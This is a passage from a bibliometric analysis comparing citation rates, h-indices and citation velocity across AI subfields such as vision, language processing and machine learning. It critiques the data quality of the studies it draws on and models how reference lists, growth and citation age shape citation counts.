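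The method assumes that papers still under observation will behave like older papers that were in the same position at the same age. If the field is changing quickly, a researcher should estimate S(t) separately for each publication period and compare the curves only up to the age the youngest group has reached.

### What early citations predict

Early citation counts are noisy. In Frachtenberg's sample, 1,191 of the 2,088 papers had no citations six months after publication, but only 32 still had none after five years. A velocity of zero at six months was therefore normal and did not mean that other researchers would ignore the paper.

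Many of the earliest citations come from the authors themselves, who already know about the paper. In Frachtenberg's Scopus data, self-citations made up an average of 56% of all citations for papers first cited within six months, against 42% for papers first cited in the following six months. The early group also had free copies online sooner, after 3.8 months rather than 5.6. So a high velocity in the first few months can mean that the authors published a follow-up or posted a preprint promptly. The share of self-citations stabilized after 12 to 18 months, which makes that a more sensible age to first measure velocity.

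After that, early citations are a reasonable guide to the next few years. Frachtenberg found that the papers with the most citations after five years had also tended to gain them earlier. The median paper gained citations at an almost constant 0.43 a month after its first year, so a straight line through its early counts would have predicted its five-year count well. This would have worked less well for individual papers, because the gap between the most and least cited kept widening.

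*Qualifying threshold of "take-off" stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2019) examines when citations to top-ranked papers begin to take off. It borrows the idea of take-off from Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which adoption speeds up once 10 to 25% of the eventual adopters have joined. The sample was 7,927 papers from 2008 that ranked in the top 1% for their field and year, with citations counted up to 2017. Most had received 10% of those citations within two years and 25% within four.

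That is slower than a steady rate, at which a paper would have 10% of its ten-year citations after one year and 25% after two and a half. A committee looking at one of these highly successful papers after two years might have seen only a tenth of the citations the paper would have by 2017.

Papers in clinical medicine and the life sciences took off first, papers with short reference lists took longer, and papers that cited recent work rose faster. AI papers tend to cite recent work, so they might take off sooner than most, but Liang and colleagues' sample covers all of science and can't show whether they do.

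Their study also can't show whether a fast start predicts success, because it included only papers that had already succeeded and not those that started equally fast and then faded. A model that Wang and colleagues published in 2013 comes closer to a forecast. It combines cumulative advantage (papers attract more citations because they are already highly cited), ageing, and a "fitness" value for each paper. According to Liang and colleagues, it gave the right range of citations for 93.5% of papers 25 years later, though predicting a range is easier than predicting an exact number.

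A paper's later citation count is partly predictable before it has any citations. Li and Jacobson trained a neural network to predict five-year citation counts from only the title, abstract and publication date. For papers from early 2021, the predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Part of this success probably comes from recognising the field, since the model ranked computer science, mathematics and physics papers together and Li and Jacobson did not adjust the counts for field. A model that only distinguished vision papers from pure mathematics papers would do better than chance, because vision papers collect more citations. High early velocity may likewise reflect a popular topic as much as anything particular to the paper.

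### Papers that researchers recognise late

Some papers gain few citations for years and then many, and bibliometricians call the extreme cases "sleeping beauties". Liang and colleagues contrast a "delayed rise–slow decline" pattern with an "early rise–rapid decline" one, and argue that counting citations over only one or two years undervalues papers that follow the first pattern. They add that papers in mathematics and the social sciences take much longer to gain recognition than those in biomedicine, so a short window favours the quicker fields. Within AI, a short window would presumably favour vision over learning theory.

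Some velocity formulas fail worse than others for such papers. If a paper gains 2 citations a year for ten years and 100 a year after that, its five-year count stays at 10 however famous it becomes. It takes about 3,670 days to reach 25 citations, so a threshold measure would rank it among the slowest papers, or omit it if the data ended after eight years. A plain average over the latest three years does pick up the change, rising from 2 in year ten to 67 in year twelve and 100 in year thirteen. But it rises only after other researchers have started citing the paper, so a hiring committee in year nine would have seen nothing unusual.

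Less extreme delays are common. After five years, the citation rates of most of Frachtenberg's systems papers were still rising or holding steady, and only 26 papers were gaining more than ten citations a month. Even a five-year window, which is long for AI hiring, would have ended before most of the papers reached their peak rate.

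## Measured differences between subfields

Studies comparing citation rates across AI and computer science cover different years, use different databases and define subfields differently, so their numbers are hard to combine. Taken in chronological order, though, they suggest that AI subfields once had fairly similar citation rates and that computer vision's rate rose above the others during the 2010s.

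### Seventeen areas of computer science

In *How Productivity and Impact Differ Across Computer Science Subareas*, Wainer and colleagues asked whether a single standard for judging computer scientists would favour some areas. They chose 17 areas and named a few leading venues for each. An algorithm then assigned researchers to an area if they had published in its venues, added any venue where most authors belonged to the area, and repeated both steps until the lists stopped changing. It sorted 56,589 researchers and 612 venues.

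The team picked 30 researchers at random from each area, skipping anyone without a full publication list online, and counted their papers from 2006 to 2010. In November 2011, the team looked up citations for the 100 papers it had sampled from each area.

Output ranged from 2.5 papers a year in management information systems to 7.8 in distributed computing. With only 30 researchers per area, most of the gaps could be due to chance. The clearest differences were between the four most productive areas (computer architecture, networking, distributed computing, and image processing and vision) and the two least productive (management information systems and operations research). Theorists also published significantly less than researchers in some of the top four areas.

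Papers in management information systems had the highest median citation rate, followed by graphics, databases, bioinformatics and human-computer interaction. Computer architecture and multimedia had the lowest. The remaining areas, including AI, machine learning, vision and theory, did not differ significantly from one another. A sample of 100 papers can be too small to detect a moderate gap, but it would probably have revealed a lead as large as the one vision conferences have today.

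Areas where researchers published more tended to have lower median citation rates. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.63 for all papers and −0.71 for conference papers alone. Wainer and colleagues found no significant correlation between an area's citation rate and its number of researchers (−0.26) or papers (−0.25). That doesn't rule out a modest effect of size, since with 17 areas a correlation needs to be about 0.5 to be significant.

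If researchers in high-output subfields get fewer citations per paper, h-indices may differ less between subfields than publication or citation rates suggest. Suppose one researcher publishes eight papers a year that each gain two citations a year, and another publishes 2.5 papers a year that each gain six. Hirsch's growth formula gives them h-indices of 16 and 18 after ten years, although their publication and citation rates each differ about threefold. The h-indices of the hypothetical vision researcher and theorist described earlier differ so much because the vision researcher publishes more papers and gets more citations per paper. In the 2013 data, vision researchers published more than theorists, but their papers did not have significantly more citations.

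The correlation describes areas, so it does not mean that an individual researcher who writes more papers will get fewer citations for each. The sample is also biased towards junior faculty at Western universities, who were the most likely to keep a complete publication list online.

### How h-indices grow in three areas

Olensky, Tsai and Chen (2016), in *H-index Sequences across Fields*, reconstructed researchers' h-indices for each year of their careers. They used the Google Scholar profiles of researchers who listed computer vision, algorithms or machine learning as an interest, and calculated each year's h-index from the dates of the articles citing each researcher's papers.

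| | Computer vision | Algorithms | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 234 | 85 | 131 |
| Median career length (years) | 9.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Median h-index | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean h-index | 9.1 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Highest h-index | 84 | 49 | 81 |
| Citing articles per researcher | 1,038 | 1,067 | 2,114 |

The last row shows each area's total divided by its number of researchers. Vision and algorithms researchers had almost the same number of citing articles on average, and machine learning researchers had twice as many. By the square-root rule, twice the citations should mean an h-index about 1.4 times as high, and the mean h-index in machine learning is 1.3 times that in the other two areas.

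The average h-index in vision, machine learning and algorithms was about the same after five and ten years, but diverged later. In vision and machine learning it kept rising in almost a straight line for 25 years, while in algorithms it rose more slowly and levelled off after about year 12. The highest h-indices already differed by year ten, at around 24 in vision and 26 in machine learning but only 12 in algorithms.

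The later divergence is much less certain than the early similarity. Only half the researchers had careers longer than ten years and about a tenth reached 25 years, so the right-hand end of each curve depends on a few people, especially in algorithms. Those people also started in the early 1990s or earlier, when all three areas were very different.

Olensky and colleagues also tested whether the h-index grows linearly over a career, as Hirsch assumed in his model. They could classify only about 60% of the careers, because their method needs more than eight years of data. Depending on the area, growth was S-shaped in 63% to 71% of the classified careers, with a slow start, a faster middle and a slower end, and linear in only 8% to 17%.

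These data come from about 2015, before most of the recent growth in AI. The hypothetical vision researcher's h-index of 37 after ten years would have been higher than anyone's in the vision sample at the same stage. Someone starting in vision today publishes into a much larger literature, so the old averages are a poor benchmark for a current candidate.

### Conferences in 2022

In Semantic Scholar's data, papers from ACL, the largest language conference, had about a fifth as many total citations by 2022 as papers from the computer vision conference CVPR. Papers from the robotics conference ICRA had slightly more than half as many as ACL papers.

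ICRA published about as many papers as CVPR, so size does not explain the robotics gap. Mean and median citations were both far higher at the vision and machine learning conferences, particularly ICLR, than at the language and robotics ones. Language was catching up, however. Among papers from 2020, those at CVPR had two to three times as many citations as those at ACL, a much smaller gap than the one between the conferences' totals.

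Citations were also very unequal within conferences. Among 2016 papers from 12 leading AI conferences, the top 1% had 53% of the citations and the bottom half had less than 3%.

### The largest comparison

Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in May 2026, using 106,622 papers published between 2000 and mid-2024. They took their five subfields and 13 conferences from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at leading conferences. They collected the papers' DOIs from DBLP and used them to look up citations in OpenAlex. They left out workshop papers, short papers and posters.

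CVPR had by far the highest h-index, at 634, and all three vision conferences were above 350. ICML and NeurIPS were between 300 and 400. IJCAI, ICLR, NAACL and SIGIR were all around 200. These figures cover each conference's papers from the whole period, unlike Google's five-year h5-index.

If the square-root rule held for conferences, CVPR's threefold lead over SIGIR in h-index would mean about ten times as many citations. The number of papers may explain some of vision's lead, but probably not all of it, because the three vision conferences have about 9,600 papers each in the data, fewer than the average of 12,100 for the two general AI conferences.

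Vision papers also gained citations fastest. Those that reached 25 citations took around 800 days on average. In web and information retrieval, the average fell from about 1,000 days to 800 over the study period. The gap was wider among the most cited fifth of papers. In vision, the average time these papers took to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400 during the 2010s, while the average across all five subfields fell only to 800. Before 2015, the subfields differed little in this time.

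Because the averages leave out papers that never reach the threshold, they probably understate vision's lead over less-cited subfields.

The subfields also differ in how widely their citations are spread across disciplines. Li and colleagues measured this for each paper using Shannon entropy, which is higher when citations come from more disciplines in more equal shares. Vision and machine learning averaged about 2.0, while web and retrieval averaged about 1.4. If Li and colleagues used natural logarithms, these averages correspond to about seven and four equally represented disciplines.

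Within AI, vision papers mostly cite other vision papers. Li and colleagues divided the number of citations between each pair of subfields by the number expected if citations were spread at random in proportion to how many papers each subfield has. This ratio was 5.3 for citations within vision, 4.6 within language processing, and 4.4 within web and retrieval. Between the early 2000s and the early 2020s, it rose from 4.1 to 6.2 within vision but fell from 2.0 to 0.4 within general AI. The formula does not adjust for some subfields having longer reference lists, so part of vision's high ratio may reflect vision papers citing more papers of every kind.

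Individual researchers' h-indices look very similar across the five subfields. The median was about 10 in each, though slightly lower in language processing, and more than 88% of the 111,329 authors had an h-index of 29 or below. This fits the finding by Olensky and colleagues that h-indices are similar in the first ten years of a career. These figures are weak evidence about senior researchers, who are a minority of authors. Many people also publish in several subfields, and their h-index includes all their papers, which makes the medians more similar.

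OpenAlex's author records add some error. One record, for "Xiaohong Chen", has 19,030 publications and an h-index of 254, presumably because the database has merged several people with the same name. Only 0.31% of the authors have an h-index above 100, so cases this extreme should have little effect on the medians.

### Missing and misdated papers

Relying on DOIs is a serious weakness because many machine learning papers do not have them. ICLR publishes its papers on OpenReview and ICML publishes in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, and neither outlet normally assigns DOIs. The MasterSet collection by Ratul and colleagues includes the same conferences for four of the five subfields, so it gives a rough check on how many papers are missing.

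| Subfield | Papers in Li and colleagues | Papers in MasterSet | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 24,248 | 24,797 | 98% |
| Computer vision | 28,934 | 33,757 | 86% |
| Machine learning | 23,135 | 59,950 | 39% |
| Language processing | 7,280 | 22,917 | 32% |
| Web and information retrieval | 23,025 | not included | – |

Some of the difference is legitimate, because MasterSet runs to 2025 and machine learning conferences have grown especially fast, but most of it is not. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 22,661 papers between 2019 and 2023, almost as many as Li and colleagues have for nearly 25 years. The online database *CV+ML Paper Atlas* also suggests a large shortfall. It holds 111,939 papers from the six vision and machine learning conferences and one smaller vision conference, compared with 52,069 for the six in the 2026 study, though it covers 1987 to 2025.

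Missing papers lower a conference's h-index. If the relationship that Radicchi and Castellano found for researchers also holds for conferences, losing a random half of the papers would cut the h-index by about a third. Vision is missing far fewer papers than machine learning, so its measured lead is probably too large.

The counts for language processing and for web and retrieval also look wrong, most likely because Li and colleagues swapped the two rows in their table. To reach the 23,025 full papers listed for web and retrieval, SIGIR and WWW would each have had to publish an average of about 470 a year since 2000, which is hard to believe of conferences that were small in the early 2000s. The 23,025 is also very close to MasterSet's count for language processing, 22,917. Even if the counts were swapped, the citation results could still be right, since the lists of most cited papers put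 the language model BERT under language processing and recommender systems under web and retrieval.

A swap would cause larger errors if it also affected the ratios of actual to expected citations. The expected number of citations within a subfield is proportional to the square of its paper count, and the two counts differ by a factor of 3.2, so the ratios would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

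Some publication dates are wrong too. In the 2026 data, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, is dated 2017 and reached 25 citations in only 20 days. The date probably comes from a 2017 reprint in Communications of the ACM, which has a DOI, and AlexNet was already famous by then. The first paper on generative adversarial networks, which pit two neural networks against each other to produce realistic images, came out in 2014 but is also dated 2017, with 25 citations after 17 days.

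Preprints cause similar distortions even when the conference date is right. CSWin Transformer, a vision paper from 2022, reached 25 citations in one day by this measure, and the object detector YOLOv7 reached 100 in 15 days. Researchers had been citing both preprints for months before the conferences. Four of the five fastest vision papers took between 14 and 19 days to reach 25 citations, while the five fastest in web and retrieval took 122 to 142 days. Earlier preprints in vision may explain part of that gap. One of the five web and retrieval entries is the complete proceedings of SIGIR 2024 rather than a single paper.

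### Impossible exponents

Li and colleagues fitted a power law, y = C · x^(−α), to each subfield. The exponent α averages about 1,200 for machine learning and 900 for web and retrieval, with a maximum of 1,397. These values are impossible, because with α equal to 1,200, the second most cited paper would have 1/2^1200 as many citations as the first, which is effectively zero.

The reported exponents may have a misplaced decimal point, though this is a guess. Exponents of 1.2 for machine learning and 0.9 for web and retrieval would be quite ordinary. The tenth most cited paper would then have 6% of the top paper's citations in machine learning and 13% in web and retrieval, which fits the paper's conclusion that citations are less concentrated in web and retrieval.

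C is meant to be the top paper's citation count, but Li and colleagues report a C as high as 1,416,021, when the most cited paper in their data has 21,210 citations. The gap may come from the fit rather than a typing error, because a line that fits thousands of ordinary papers can be far too high for the few at the top. With that C and an exponent of 1.4, the formula gives a believable 90 or so citations for the thousandth paper, but 1.4 million for the first. In that case, C is only the line's value at rank one, and comparing it between subfields reveals little about their most cited papers.

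Other figures from Li and colleagues also conflict, so their broad rankings are more useful than their exact numbers. They write that the highest citation count in web and retrieval stayed around 150, but their list includes a paper from that subfield with 2,549 citations. They also say that before 2015 the fastest subfield reached 100 citations about 400 days sooner than the slowest, then give a gap of 700 days between vision and general AI, though the second figure may refer to later years.

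### ICLR on Google Scholar

Li and colleagues suggest that ICLR's h-index is low because the conference started only in 2013. Google's figures are inconsistent with this explanation. The table compares the h-indices from the 2026 study with two sets of h5-indices. The first, from West's *Top 10 Most Coveted Academic Conferences in the World Revealed*, covers papers from 2020 to 2024. The second, from an undated list on Paper Copilot, is probably based on an earlier edition of Google's rankings.

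| Conference | h-index, 2000 to mid-2024 (Li and colleagues) | h5-index, 2020–2024 (West) | h5-index, undated (Paper Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 634 | 450 | – |
| NeurIPS | 300–400 | 371 | 337 |
| ICLR | about 200 | 362 | 304 |
| ICML | 300–400 | – | 268 |
| IJCAI | about 200 | – | 136 |

Missing or split records are the most plausible reason ICLR's h-index is only about 200 in OpenAlex. The conference's short history cannot explain it, because ICLR reaches 362 on Google Scholar with only five years of papers, and adding more years can never lower an h-index. Google Scholar counts more citations than OpenAlex for most papers, but that should raise the figures for every conference, and CVPR's h-index is more than three times ICLR's in the 2026 study but only 1.2 times ICLR's in Google's data.

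ICLR's most cited papers support this explanation. A statistics page called *International Conference on Learning Representations* lists 57,099 citations for the paper that introduced the vision transformer and 16,298 for LoRA, an efficient method of adapting large language models. Neither is among the five most cited machine learning papers in the 2026 study, although the fifth has only 5,611 citations.

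CVPR has a modest lead over the main machine learning conferences. Google Scholar's rankings are less useful for smaller subfields because they include only selected conferences and leave out any publication with fewer than 100 articles in five years. Paper Copilot gives an h5-index of 88 for the robot learning conference CoRL but none for COLT, the main conference on learning theory, so its list cannot show how far behind theory is.

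### AI safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, found in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 had an average of 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported that for articles published between 2018 and 2023, the safety average had fallen to 28, while the overall AI average was still 16.

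ETO counts a very wide range of work as safety research, with prominent clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It wrote its own definition because no accepted one existed, and its staff labeled articles to refine and test it. A machine learning model then applied the definition to the whole collection and identified about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, including some false positives. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. ETO's average is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers cite work on, for example, whether an AI system might deceive its developers.

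A 2026 update, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, extended the data to 2019–2024 and added figures for autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating agents. ETO's pages for AI safety, computer vision and AI as a whole give average citations by country. The table shows these averages for articles with American authors and articles with Chinese authors, both for all such articles and for those among the most cited 10% in their topic and year.

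| Topic | United States, all articles | China, all articles | United States, top 10% | China, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 48.1 | 35.5 | 235.3 | 171.8 |
| Computer vision | 45.6 | 25.2 | 198.3 | 134.7 |
| All AI | 33.9 | 22.3 | 152.6 | 114.8 |
| Autonomy | – | – | 143 | 120 |

Safety's citation advantage is smaller within countries than the two-to-one ratio worldwide. Safety articles average more citations in all nine countries that appear in the main lists for both safety and all AI, but the margin ranges from 11% in Britain to 94% in Japan, with a median of 33%. Part of the worldwide gap must therefore come from where the authors work. American organisations, whose articles have high citation averages, contribute to 21% of safety articles and 14% of AI articles. India, whose articles have low averages, contributes to 4% of safety articles and 10% of AI articles.

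Safety output has grown faster than AI output in both the United States and China, so the average safety article has had less time to gain citations. This probably lowers safety's average and may be one reason it fell from 33 to 28. All these figures are means, so a few highly cited papers on fairness or explainability could account for much of safety's lead.

### Where the studies agree

The table lists findings that at least two of the comparisons support.

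| Finding | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI subfields were closer together before the mid-2010s | Wainer and colleagues: no significant differences in median citations among AI, machine learning, vision and theory papers from 2006. Li and colleagues: similar times to 100 citations before 2015 | Small samples in the first study, dating errors in the second |
| Vision conferences now collect more citations than language conferences | Li and colleagues; Semantic Scholar data from 2022 | Many language papers may be missing from the first, and the gap was narrowing in the second |
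| A subfield's size does not explain its citation rate | Wainer and colleagues: no significant correlation with size. Semantic Scholar data from 2022: ICRA matched CVPR in papers but had a tenth of the citations | With 17 areas, a modest effect of size could go unnoticed |
| Typical researchers' h-indices differ little between subfields | Olensky and colleagues: similar averages after five and ten years. Li and colleagues: medians of about 10 in all five subfields | Few senior researchers in either sample |
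| A small share of papers receives most of the citations | Li and colleagues; Semantic Scholar data from 2022 | The power-law figures in the first are unreliable |

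## How reference lists, growth and speed set a subfield's citation rate

Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper. A subfield's average citation rate therefore depends on how many references its authors include, how old the papers they cite are, how fast the subfield is growing, and how many references come from outside it.

### Counting from the reference lists

In a hypothetical closed subfield, papers cite only one another. The number of papers grows at a yearly rate g. Each paper has R references, and a share w(a) of them goes to papers that are a years old.

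If the subfield publishes N papers this year, it will publish N(1+g)^a papers in a years' time. Each of those will contain R·w(a) references to this year's papers. Multiplying the two gives the citations that this year's papers receive in that later year, and dividing by N gives the average per paper. Adding up all the later years gives the lifetime average:

citations per paper = R × Σ w(a)(1+g)^a

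Suppose each paper in a fast subfield cites 40 papers, all three years old, and the subfield grows by 25% a year. The average paper will receive 40 × 1.25³, or about 78 citations. In a slow subfield where each paper cites 25 papers, all eight years old, and growth is 5% a year, the average is 25 × 1.05⁸, or about 37.

The size of the subfield, N, cancels out because a subfield ten times as large produces ten times as many references, spread over ten times as many papers. Growth stays in the formula because the citing papers come later and outnumber the papers they cite. Without growth, the averages would equal the lengths of the reference lists, 40 and 25.

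The lag between publication and citation mainly affects velocity. Real reference lists cover a range of ages, so suppose instead that authors in the fast subfield spread their references evenly over papers one to five years old, and authors in the slow subfield over papers one to fifteen years old. The average ages are still three and eight years.

| | Fast subfield | Slow subfield | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
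| Citations after two years | 22.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Citations after five years | 82 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Lifetime citations | 82 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Time to 25 citations | 2.2 years | 11 years | – |

Papers whose lifetime citation totals differ by a factor of about two would differ by a factor of more than eight over a five-year window. A longer lag between publication and citation doesn't reduce the lifetime total, and in a growing subfield it raises the total, because more papers are being published by the time the citations arrive.

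*Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (2014) derives a version of this formula and calls it "reference-citation duality". It also allows for reference lists that grow over time. If they grow by 5% a year, the average in the first fast subfield rises from 78 to 90.

The formula gives only the average number of citations per paper, not their distribution. It also assumes steady growth, which no subfield can keep up forever. If the fast subfield stopped growing, its new papers would receive an average of 40 citations instead of 78, even if they were just as good as the earlier ones.

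### Reference lists

Reference lists in AI have become much longer. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, a rise of 5% a year. The average then fell to 55 in 2024, but they could not establish why.

Language-processing papers seem to have shorter reference lists than NeurIPS papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 21 references across about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. That average includes decades of older papers with short lists, so it exaggerates the present gap. Between 2014 and 2021, the average rose by 42%, which is also about 5% a year.

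Reference lists have grown fastest in human-computer interaction. At CHI, the field's main conference, the average list grew from 28.8 references in 2015 to 88.6 in 2024, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024). Robotics articles had about 25 references in an older comparison, *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012). None of these studies measured computer vision separately, so it is unclear whether longer lists contribute to its lead.

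Conference rules may explain some of the growth. Singh and colleagues note that EMNLP allowed an extra page for references in 2008 and ACL followed in 2009. Language conferences later removed the limit on reference pages. Wainer and colleagues found little support for the idea that strict page limits explain why papers in some conference-based areas had few citations in the 2013 comparison of 17 areas. After they accounted for total output, the share of an area's papers published in journals had no significant link with its citation rate.

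The R that fits citation data is usually smaller than the number of references printed in the paper, as *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) points out, because databases miss some of them. Database coverage can matter more than the length of the list. Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, studied the impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in one year. They split each field's average impact factor into four parts:

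- the number of articles this year divided by the number in the previous two years
- the number of references per article
- the share of references that go to work from the previous two years
- the share of those recent references that go to indexed journals.

In a model of citation differences between fields, based on 2004 data, the share of recent references that went to indexed journals accounted for 50% of the explained variation. The number of references accounted for 27%, the share going to recent work for 20%, and growth for only 3%. In computer science, 27% of references to recent work went to indexed journals, compared with 80% in molecular and cell biology. Databases now cover many more conferences, but the result shows that coverage can strongly affect a comparison between fields.

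### Growth and size

Growth could still be important in AI despite its small effect in that study, because most of the fields studied were growing by only a few percent a year and an impact factor covers too short a period for growth to compound. *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) calculates the ratio of this year's articles to those of the previous two years. The ratio is 0.5 in a field that isn't growing, 0.538 at 5% growth and 0.654 at 20%, so even 20% growth raises the average impact factor by only 31%. Over eight years, the same growth would more than quadruple the number of citing papers.

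AI subfields have grown faster than that. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, counted arXiv submissions from 2013 to 2022. Submissions grew almost 32-fold in language processing, 22-fold in computer vision and 20-fold in machine learning, or about 47%, 41% and 39% a year. Some of this growth probably came from researchers who already wrote papers but had only recently begun posting them on arXiv.

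Conference figures avoid that problem, but each describes a single venue. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counts 69 ICLR papers in 2014 and 2,261 in 2024, or growth of 42% a year. ACL grew from 147 papers to 864 over the same period, or 19% a year. ICLR was a new conference in 2014, so its rate overstates the growth of machine learning as a whole. But it has kept expanding, and Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025.

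If the arXiv figures are a fair guide, growth can't explain why vision papers have more citations than language papers. Language processing grew faster, so its papers should have received more citations if the two subfields had equally long reference lists and the same citation lags.

The evidence that growth matters is better for narrower topics. In *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, Sjögårde and Didegah (2021) grouped journal articles from 2015 into more than 4,000 topics in eight disciplines. They measured each topic's growth by dividing its number of articles in 2016–2018 by the number in 2013–2015, and they counted citations up to March 2021. Articles in faster-growing topics had more citations in all eight disciplines, after allowing for the journal's impact factor and the numbers of authors and references.

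In computational science and engineering, the discipline closest to AI, an increase of one in this growth ratio (from 1 to 2, for example) was associated with 1.86 times the odds of an article having more than three citations. The study left out conference papers, so it covers little of AI directly. It also can't separate cause from effect, since a fast-growing topic gives its early papers more potential citers and an exceptional paper can make its topic grow. Sjögårde and Didegah point out that only a few early papers are likely to be that exceptional. Mediocre papers published early in a growing topic can still benefit from its growth.

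The data also mostly support the prediction that a subfield's size does not affect its citation rate. Wainer and colleagues expected smaller areas to have lower citation rates, because fewer people would read each paper, but found no significant link. Althouse and colleagues concluded that size differences had very little influence on impact factors.

Individual conferences are a partial exception. Frachtenberg found a weak positive correlation (0.32) between a conference's size and its average citations per paper across 50 computer systems conferences. Size would account for only about a tenth of the variation, and the correlation may arise only because larger conferences tend to be more prestigious. The averages ranged from about 4 citations per paper at HCW, a small workshop, to 152 at SIGCOMM, the leading networking conference.

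Wainer and colleagues ruled out size as the explanation for the differences between areas but did not establish another. They suggested that papers on databases and graphics had high citation rates because their authors devoted more space to related work, but they did not count the references. They also did not measure growth or the age of cited papers, so their study couldn't test the rest of the formula.

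### The age of cited work

AI papers cite much more recent work than they used to. Nguyen and Eger calculated the average age of the works cited in about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 categories.

| arXiv category | Average age of cited work, 2013 (years) | Average age of cited work, 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
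| General AI | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Networking | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |

These differences could explain much of vision's lead in citation velocity. Vision authors cite the youngest work of any category in the table, so a new vision paper soon receives citations. Algorithms researchers cite work more than twice as old, and a good algorithms paper may receive most of its citations long after a hiring committee reviews it. Learning theory may fall in between, since many of its papers are in the machine learning category.

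Singh and colleagues found a similar change in natural language processing. Papers at least ten years old made up about 30% of references in 2014 but only 17.5% in 2021. The most common age for a cited paper was one year. The researchers worried that the field was forgetting good older research, a tendency they call "citational amnesia", but accepted that citation data alone can't show which old papers deserve to be cited.

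Nguyen and Eger offer the less worrying explanation that a fast-growing field has more recent work to cite. If authors were equally likely to cite any paper from the previous 20 years, the average reference in a field with no growth would be 10.5 years old. Growth alone would lower that average to 8.9 years at 5% a year and to 4.8 years at 25%. Conversely, according to *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, references became older when publishing slumped in wartime, because most of the papers available to cite dated from before the war.

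In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) found that many fields, including some in the humanities, had recently begun to cite old work less. They used OpenAlex data on 20 broad fields and two subfields, language processing and machine learning. They reject growth as the main explanation for the decline. To allow for growth, they divided each year's average reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year, and the result still fell.

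A fall in the adjusted figure can't rule out growth as the cause, because the figure also falls when the number of papers rises and the average age stays the same. The decline in slower-growing fields is a better argument against Nguyen and Eger, because it suggests that search engines, preprints or pressure to publish may also have changed how people cite. Networking is also hard to explain by growth alone, because its papers already cited recent work in 2013, although Nguyen and Eger describe the established areas of computer science as growing slowly.

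In AI, growth probably explains a good part of the change. Deep learning explains some of the rest, because it made many older methods obsolete. The cause makes little difference to citation velocity, since recent papers receive citations sooner whether authors have forgotten older papers or simply have more new ones to choose from.

### Citations from outside the subfield

In practice, papers in a subfield also cite papers in other fields and are cited by them. Relative size therefore matters, because a small subfield can gain many citations from a large neighbour.

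Suppose a methods subfield publishes 1,000 papers a year and an applications subfield publishes 10,000. Neither is growing, and every paper has 40 references, two of which go to the other subfield. Methods papers receive an average of 38 citations from their own subfield and 20 from the other (20,000 references shared among 1,000 papers). Applications papers receive an average of 38 from their own subfield and only 0.2 from the other. Methods papers therefore average about 50% more citations (58 against 38.2), even though authors in both subfields cite in the same way.

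General-purpose methods benefit most because people working on other problems can use them. A biologist who trains a neural network may cite the paper that introduced the software or the network design, but has little reason to cite a theorem about how many examples a learning algorithm needs. The paper on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, is among the five most cited machine learning papers that Li and colleagues list.

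Citations between AI subfields are very uneven. In Li and colleagues' data, vision papers cited machine learning papers 1.1 times as often as expected from the subfields' sizes, while machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at most 0.3 times as often as expected. The expected number is the same in both directions, so machine learning received at least 3.7 citations from vision for each citation it made to vision. The ratio for vision papers citing machine learning rose from 0.8 in the early 2000s to 1.3 in the early 2020s.

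Vision has gained citations from other subfields too. Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, compared papers on neural networks with other AI papers before and after 2012, the year AlexNet succeeded in image recognition. The rate at which speech recognition papers cited vision work rose 17.4 percentage points more among the neural network papers than among the others. For language papers, the difference was 7.1 points.

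Ochiai and Matsuo interpret these differences as effects of deep learning. This interpretation requires the two groups to have followed similar trends before 2012, but most of the subfields failed that test in a related analysis of publication numbers. The figures are good evidence that speech and language researchers began to cite more vision work, but weaker evidence of how much of the change deep learning caused.

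Language processing seems to give more citations than it receives. Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, counted about 3.1 million citations from 77,000 language papers but only 1.8 million citations to them. Some of the difference arises because recent papers have had little time to be cited. Such an imbalance would still help explain why language papers have fewer citations than vision papers despite language processing's faster growth.

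Many citations to AI also come from outside computer science. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that papers in other disciplines are more likely to cite computer science if they use AI methods. The papers that used AI methods cited computer science almost as often as they cited all other outside fields combined.

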